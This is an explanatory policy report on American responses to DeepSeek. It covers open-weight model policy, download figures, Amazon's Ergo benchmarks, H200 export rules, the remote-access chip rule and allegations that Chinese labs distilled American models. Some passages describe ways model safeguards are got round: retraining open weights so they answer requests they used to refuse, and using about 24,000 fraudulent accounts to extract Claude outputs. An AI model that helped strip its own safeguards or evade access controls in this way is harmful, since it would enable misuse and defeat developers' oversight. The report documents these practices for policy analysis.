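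On 15 September China's competition authority issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which the authority approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020. The authority said Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, which Nvidia had done to comply with American export controls.

Kress said in November that large orders for the H20 had never arrived, and blamed political tensions and growing competition in China. That month Nvidia (2025) told investors it could not offer China a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve.

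## Federal support for American open-weight models

In 2025 the Trump administration said it wanted American companies to release free models that could compete with Chinese ones. In 2023, officials had mainly asked whether companies should release powerful models at all. Chip controls may slow work on future Chinese models, but anyone can already download the existing ones, and only another free model can compete with those directly.

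### The question before DeepSeek

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg after the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online. They warned that people could use the model for fraud, harassment and malware. That October, Biden's executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the department's telecommunications office, NTIA, invited comments on the risks and benefits of such models and on possible rules for them.

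NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) in July 2024. It assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the harm they could add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. NTIA concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It left open the possibility of later restrictions, recommending that officials collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and act if the risks grew.

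Washington had therefore decided against restricting open models six months before R1. Meta had already made the argument from competition to the same office in March 2024, the month that JD Vance, then a senator, was calling open source the answer to political bias in AI. Supporters of open models had previously had to argue that a foreign rival might one day set the standard, but after R1 they could point to one that American cloud companies were already offering to customers.

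### What the AI Action Plan says

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives three practical reasons to support open models in a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments.

The fourth reason is about other countries. America needs "leading open models founded on American values", in a passage FedScoop (2025) quoted, because open models could become global standards in business and research. The White House left the decision to release a model to its developer and promised only a supportive environment. It made five recommendations:

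- **A market for computing.** Large cloud companies often want long contracts that academics and small firms cannot afford. Agencies should help industry develop spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, so that people can buy computing in smaller amounts.
- **Private resources for researchers.** Technology companies should contribute more chips, models, data and software to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing.
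- **A permanent NAIRR.** The government should build a lean organisation to run the programme after the pilot.
- **A research plan.** The White House science office should publish a new strategy for federal AI research.
- **Small businesses.** NTIA should bring companies together to encourage smaller firms to adopt open models.

None of the five pays a company to train an open model. Three aim to give researchers and small firms more computing or other resources, which they could equally use to adapt Alibaba's Qwen. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 under Biden's order, so NAIRR wasn't a response to DeepSeek.

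### Which steps carried money

The clearest federal funding came on 14 August 2025, three weeks after the AI Action Plan, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. NSF's share was $75 million, and Nvidia's was $77 million in hardware and software. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, so other scientists can check how a model came to behave as it does.

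NSF presented the award as support for the Action Plan, but the selection must have begun before the plan, because an agency does not choose a project of that size in three weeks. The money came from an existing programme for research infrastructure.

The sum is large for an academic project and small for an AI company. NSF's $75 million is about 13 times what DeepSeek reported for V3's training run, though Ai2 also has to pay for salaries and experiments, which that figure left out. A campaign called the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, wanted laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, renting one such cluster would cost

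10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $175 million a year

The whole five-year award, including Nvidia's part, would rent it for about ten months.

Other steps provided less money, or none specifically for open models. NSF offered up to $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR. Trump's export order of July 2025 lets companies seek federal loans and guarantees to sell packages of American AI abroad, but those packages can contain either open or closed models. The government made Llama available to all agencies that September without having to buy it, because the model was free. Trump's proposed 2026 budget would have cut NSF's funding by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relied on NSF to support open research. Congress kept most of the money.

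The next significant help for open-weight models was an exemption from a voluntary vetting scheme. In August 2026 the White House told companies how it would vet the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. Three people familiar with the policy said the vetting would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华网, 2026) relayed American reports that officials might still review an exempt model later if its abilities increased sharply.

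Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said around the same time that the government wanted to support an American open-source ecosystem, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the national security technology strategy the White House published that month does not mention open weights. The strategy lists 15 critical technologies and 12 AI subfields, but it describes these lists as incomplete, so the omission may mean little. Stan also noted that the science office still had to produce an AI plan, apparently the research strategy recommended 13 months earlier.

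### OpenAI, Nvidia and the ATOM Project

Four days after Nvidia's shares fell, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority.

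OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has 117 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion per token, and can run on one high-end chip. Both have a permissive licence that lets companies modify and sell them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that month that the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models was one factor in the decision to release them.

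This is good evidence that Chinese competition changed what a leading American company did. It is less clear how much DeepSeek in particular contributed, because Alibaba and others had also released strong models by August. Federal policy probably contributed little, since OpenAI had announced in March, four months before the Action Plan, that an open model was coming.

Nvidia had a different reason to release open models. It sells chips to anyone who runs them, whereas a market with a few closed developers would leave it dependent on customers who can design their own chips. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Ai2's models, made this point in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026). He called open models one of Jensen Huang's more ambitious bets and credited him with investing heavily in them.

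Lambert had started the ATOM Project in August 2025, arguing that the United States was losing its lead in open models and needed laboratories devoted to building them. Money alone might not be enough to create such laboratories. In a podcast that Lambert quoted, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the shortage was of talent, because most of the best people worked for a few large companies. He noted that Meta and Google DeepMind had at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories while spending more.

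### What the download counts show

Lambert also produced some of the best figures on the use of open models, working with Florian Brand to count downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), they found that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025, about when Trump published the Action Plan. The table compares their figures with those in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal records.

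| Measure | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 | Lambert and Brand | 97 million | 177 million |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 1,150 million | 723 million |
| Share of new derivative models, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 70% | About 26% |
| Share of all downloads, 2020–2025 | Longpre and colleagues | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| Share of downloads of models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% |

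A derivative is a model made by adapting another, for instance by training it further on medical records. Derivatives are arguably a better sign of influence than downloads, because adapting a model takes effort. China's share of new derivatives was 10% in November 2023. The Chinese share of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

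Both studies show China overtaking the United States, but by very different margins. Lambert and Brand selected prominent language models and credited each to the company that released it. Longpre and colleagues included image, speech and other models, and counted only one download per user per day. More than half the recent downloads in their study were credited to individuals and online groups without a clear nationality.

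That last rule affects which Chinese company looks important. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1,150 million Chinese downloads, and its rise began with a version released in September 2024, before DeepSeek's V3 or R1. Longpre and colleagues attributed 9.6% of downloads of recent models to DeepSeek and 4.6% to Qwen. Qwen's many small models are convenient for automatic software tests, which may download the same file repeatedly, so the stricter rule probably removes more of Qwen's total than of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek could have been a minor part of the Chinese advance or the largest part, depending on the counting method.

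Download counts have further problems. A bank that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees counts as one download, while a student's faulty script can count as hundreds. Other sites also distribute models. Three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. OpenRouter measures actual use, but Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a general guide because its customers and selection of models are unusual. Lambert also has an interest in the result because he campaigns for American open models. Despite these problems, the evidence all shows a shift in the same direction.

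American releases did find users. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculated

relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest downloads in its size class after t days

The larger gpt-oss model scored about 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1. The high American scores partly reflect weak competition, since few popular models are that size. But by May 2026 the larger gpt-oss had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 24.8 million for R1, which had come out more than six months earlier. OpenAI showed that an American company could still win users, but it didn't reverse the overall trend, because Chinese companies released many more models.

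### Amazon's Ergo and the gap in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, Lambert thought the best recent Western open model was Inkling 2 Small, from the San Francisco start-up Thinking Machines, but judged it far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Amazon released a stronger American model, Ergo, on 1 December. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, and its licence lets companies adapt and sell it if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use rules (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*).

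The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon put more emphasis on speed, price and customers' control over their data, though it also advertised Ergo's rank among American open models and used Kimi as the baseline for cost. The scores below come from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself.

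| Test | Ergo (US) | Inkling 2 Small (US) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Best closed US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 51.3 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 74.2 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder software) | 31.5 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 12.9 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
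| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 2.9 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | 70.0 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 76.4 |

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests and lost on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because no developer could have trained on them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 gives that view some support, as V4 did much worse on unseen tasks than on public ones. But Amazon drew its private tasks from its own businesses, the work it would most want Ergo to do well. An outside test on unseen tasks would compare the two models more reliably.

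Ergo has at least brought American open models close to Chinese ones. On these figures, it is somewhat behind the best Chinese open model and ahead of the next, GLM 5.3, on most tests. The best closed American models are well ahead of both countries' open models on the hardest tasks. Amazon also has a commercial reason to give Ergo away, since it rents out computers and makes chips that customers can use to run it.

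The price of using Chinese models may also rise. DeepSeek's licence is permissive, but Kimi K3's requires larger companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, as Lambert noted in a lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). Meta's latest open model has a similar condition.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can fix a closed model or switch it off if it finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can do that once the weights are published, because other people already have copies. Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that those people can also retrain a model, often easily, to answer requests it used to refuse. Hedlin cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If so, when a new closed model can exploit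 certain weaknesses, defenders have about half a year to repair them before anyone can try to exploit them with an unrestricted open model.

In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a statement supporting open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need capable models too, that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. Guancha reported that Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

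The reply about defenders is reasonable for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help repair it. It is weaker for biology, because a model can help someone design a pathogen faster than people can produce vaccines or hospital beds.

Another reply to safety concerns about open weights is that a new model may add little risk beyond that of models already available. OpenAI twice delayed gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, and Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Its researchers then simulated an attacker by retraining the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and was at most slightly better in biology than existing open models, several of them Chinese, so withholding gpt-oss would have protected people very little.

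But that defence works only for a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. The Action Plan calls for *leading* American open models, and a leading model adds abilities that nobody could previously download, so supporters can rely on this defence less as the policy succeeds. The exemption from vetting has the same weakness. Testing before release matters most for a model that its developer cannot withdraw, and officials who wait for a jump in ability may discover it only after publication.

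Hedlin proposed that the government make safer American open models a national priority, since people will otherwise build on Chinese ones. This could work for protections that users want and have no reason to remove, such as resistance to hijacking. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to alter.

By 2026, federal officials raised safety concerns mostly about Chinese models, as CAISI did in its assessments and a group of lawmakers did when they asked about backdoors. The main exceptions were Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing before release, whether they published the weights or only sold access. Lambert expected more opposition to open models after the November 2026 elections, from Democrats who wanted to regulate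 AI and generally considered such models unsafe. He thought a single strong Chinese release or major hack could lead to restrictions. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* called for a legal safe harbour to protect American developers who release weights.

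## H200 sales to China and the chip rules of 2026

On 8 December 2025, eight months after restricting the H20, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell the chip there. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,840, 6.7 times the H20's. Nvidia could sell only to "approved customers", Fortune (2025) reported, and the government would take 25%. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips in China.

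The announcement ended weeks of discussion among Trump's advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump said he had told Xi about it and that Xi had responded favourably. Reuters reported in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) that the decision appeared to settle an argument over whether American companies should keep their lead by selling to China or by withholding chips. It added that Beijing had told its companies not to use American technology, so the permission might not produce many sales.

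Officials had defended H20 sales by calling the chip weak, an argument they could not make for the H200, which is good at both training and running models.

### The conditions of the January rule

BIS set the terms in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 15 January 2026. Nvidia still needs a licence to sell H200s to China, but BIS no longer refuses by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for case-by-case review.

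The rule caps the total processing performance of each chip model sent to China at half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send 500,000 to China. The count starts from when the chip first went on sale, so the quota was already large when the rule took effect. It will grow slowly because American customers are moving to newer chips.

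Nvidia must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made. If that is still true, the second promise is hard to keep, because every H200 made for China uses capacity that could have made chips for another buyer.

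The chips also may not go to military or intelligence users. The buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely and describe its physical security. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the United States, although it may test only a sample from each batch.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese firm could therefore find it easier to get H200s licensed for use in Shanghai than at a subsidiary in Malaysia. The policy makes some sense as a way to count chips and limit diversion, but it does little to keep computing power out of China.

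### A tariff in place of the 15% share

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January BIS rule in practice prevents the chips from going directly from there to China. Its case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and the laboratory has to test the chips inside US customs territory. Chips bound for China therefore enter the United States first, and the government charges a 25% import tariff on them there, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explained. The BIS rule itself sets no fee.

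The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15% share of H20 revenue, which resembled both an export tax and a forbidden licence fee. Congress may tax imports, and a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump imposed the tariff under that law in a published proclamation, so Nvidia is legally required to pay it. For the H20, officials had only told Nvidia that they expected a share of sales.

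The tariff is still open to challenge. It exempts chips that stay in American data centres, so it falls mostly on chips that are about to leave, even though the law behind it concerns dangerous imports. A court that considered the two measures together could treat the tariff as a charge on exports, collected early. Sending the chips through the United States also weakens one of the government's best defences of the 15% share, which is that chips shipped from Taiwan to China never leave an American state.

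### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress had wanted to restrict such sales before Trump approved them. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Jim Banks with support from Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed 77–20 in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against the measure. Negotiators left it out of the final text, released on 7 December, the day before Trump announced the H200 sales.

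The January rule adopted part of the bill by requiring Nvidia to certify that exports would not delay American orders. But the rule relies on Nvidia's own account of its orders and factories, and BIS can change the rule without congressional approval.

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require exporters to build location checks into their advanced chips and to tell BIS if chips turn up in the wrong place. This would help with chips diverted after a legal sale, but it would not affect sales to China that the government has approved.

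Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress a say over the approvals. The bill would treat chip exports to China somewhat like arms sales, with 30 days for Congress to review a licence and block it. Mast's committee approved the bill 42–2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect, and sent it to the full House.

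Even if the bill became law, the president would have the advantage, because Congress would have to block a sale by a joint resolution, which he can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The review period would matter more for delaying and publicising sales than for stopping them. Still, many Republicans on the committee were willing to vote against Trump's chip policy when the question came up on its own. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, had depended on a defence bill that party leaders and the White House could negotiate over.

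### What happened to the chips

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, AsiaOne reported, but Beijing was slower to approve imports. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though the number of licensed buyers was growing. The first chips arrived in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

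By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of that allowance. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, which has a separate customs border with mainland China, and Beijing had not yet let them across. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already arrived.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, up from about $50 million of H20s in the same quarter a year earlier. The 25% tariff could raise up to $600 million on the $2.4 billion, whereas the 15% share would have raised about $7.5 million on the H20s.

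The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage, because it would mean a price of $4,000 each. In 2025 Anthropic valued 1,700 of the older H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, which would be consistent with ten buyers taking 10,000 each. The chips stored in Hong Kong would be worth about $14 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

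Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are the most obvious explanation, since Nvidia gains little by sending more chips to a warehouse. But Nvidia also had its own reasons to stop, because Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before and Congress was asking about the company's Chinese business.

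Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the H20. The H200 was far better, and Chinese companies were short of computing power, but the government still put its own chip industry first. The large influx of H200s that some feared has not happened, at least while Beijing keeps the chips in Hong Kong.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. This was legal for years because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So even when the government blocked Nvidia from shipping a chip to China, it could not stop a Malaysian data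 centre from renting that chip to a Chinese customer.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close that gap. It attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

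The rule applies to customers headquartered in the embargoed countries, wherever their data centres are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it much more narrowly, as covering data centres located in those countries.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, either at one site or across sites that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H200s that is

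12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757 chips

DeepSeek's training runs give an idea of what 757 chips can do. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose processing speed matches the H200's, so a rented cluster of that size would be 2.7 times over the limit. But a customer that stayed just below it could still repeat the work more slowly:

| Training run | Chip-hours DeepSeek reported | Time on 757 chips |
|---|---|---|
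| V3, main run | 2,664,000 | About 147 days |
| R1, all stages after V3 | 147,000 | About 8 days |

The threshold would therefore not prevent another R1. It is better suited to limiting the much larger training runs of 2026 and to stopping a company from serving a popular model to millions of users from one foreign site. A company could still serve those users by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. Splitting up a training run that way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

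BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. This should help companies like ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The exemption also creates an enforcement problem, since the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the data centre's operator would have to know which task they were running.

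Under the rule, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, because officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made abroad, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after saying it would.

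China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The smuggling hearing

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had reportedly resigned days earlier after reports about his personal conduct. The reports included claims of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang disputes.

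The scandal may have hastened the rule, but it can't have produced it, because officials do not write 132 pages on cloud computing and chip factories in a few days. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule was nearly finished and could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed keen to share the responsibility. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

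Huang was back in his job by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he told the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

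Prosecutors had been producing evidence of chip smuggling for some time. On the day Trump approved the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China.

The Megaspeed case is potentially much bigger. Johnson cited reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was a crime, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies was generally allowed until November 2026. Jensen Huang told the senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman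 and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren's point is the more awkward one for the administration, because better policing of smugglers would not affect the H200s that the Commerce Department licensed. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

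Huang also testified that Trump phoned him twice while he was out of his job, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The calls came after the H200 decision, so they cannot explain it, but they show how close Huang was to the White House.

### How much DeepSeek still mattered

Neither the January rule nor the announcement of the November rule mentions DeepSeek. AsiaOne attributed the H200 decision to Trump's summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Huang. The lobbying is probably the better explanation, because Nvidia had wanted the Chinese market back since April 2025, and Xi made very little use of the licences if they were a concession to him.

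Trade bargaining is a better explanation for another chip-related decision. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed an easy way around the blacklist. After the Busan summit, it suspended that rule for a year as part of a truce in which China held back new controls on rare earths. BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A week later, in the same month, it tightened other controls on Chinese companies with the data-centre rule.

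DeepSeek's own experience supported the case against selling the H200 to China. A week before Trump's announcement, the company released V3.2 and attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to training it with less computing power than its leading competitors used. H200s would help make up that shortfall. Legislators who had cited DeepSeek in early 2025 wanted tighter controls, but Trump decided to allow the sales.

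In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that China's military later used the models. He wanted strict enforcement of the new H200 conditions. Nvidia gave the help in 2024, when there was no public sign that the military was involved, so the letter supports checking on customers more than it shows wrongdoing by Nvidia. In February, a senior administration official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which no one may legally send to China, but did not explain how the government knew.

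DeepSeek had less influence on the November rule. The company said it had trained V3 and R1 on its own chips, so its success did not depend on renting chips abroad. The House had also passed a bill to close the remote-access gap in September 2024, three months before DeepSeek released V3. It passed another by 369–22 in January 2026.

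## Distillation charges, the trade blacklist and the federal removal order

While the Trump administration was licensing H200 sales to China in 2026, other parts of the government acted against DeepSeek. In July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products, and in September three security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models. But to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration held back an Entity List entry that would have restricted DeepSeek's American suppliers.

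### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. Each token adds a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

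The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's token a 10% chance, and 0.7 if it gave the token a 50% chance. Training lowers the total penalty, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone with a customer account can try it.

DeepSeek's R1 paper demonstrates why developers use distillation. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in two ways. It solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, and 72.6% when trained instead on answers written by R1. They added that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation is thus a cheap way to catch up with the best models, which is what Robert Trager thought investors feared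 in January 2025, but it is poorly suited to surpassing them.

Distillation is common and not itself illegal. American companies use it to make small versions of their own large models, and DeepSeek's licence lets anyone do the same with R1. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this breaks a contract. Using false accounts to get around a block could raise further legal problems.

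### From OpenAI's suspicion to Anthropic's numbers

David Sacks told Fox News on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times around the same time that it had seen some evidence of this. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published the evidence. OpenAI later described a resemblance in phrasing to the House Select Committee, but this could have had an innocent cause.

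DeepSeek offered such a cause that September, in the revised version of its R1 paper. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not collected them deliberately. Accidental collection is plausible, but it doesn't explain why anyone at DeepSeek would have needed disguised accounts.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, and had reached the models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, said the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

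DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges, or 1%, compared with more than 13 million for MiniMax and more than 3.4 million for Moonshot. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through details attached to their requests. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked examples to imitate. Others asked Claude to grade answers, or to rewrite replies on politically sensitive subjects so they would pass Chinese censorship.

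Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion, about a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3. That is too little to teach a model language or general knowledge, but it could matter in the last stages of training, when developers use far less data and choose it carefully. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it released with R1.

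### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI formally made the charge in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Period | What the agencies alleged |
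|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Copied reasoning and specialist skills from 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
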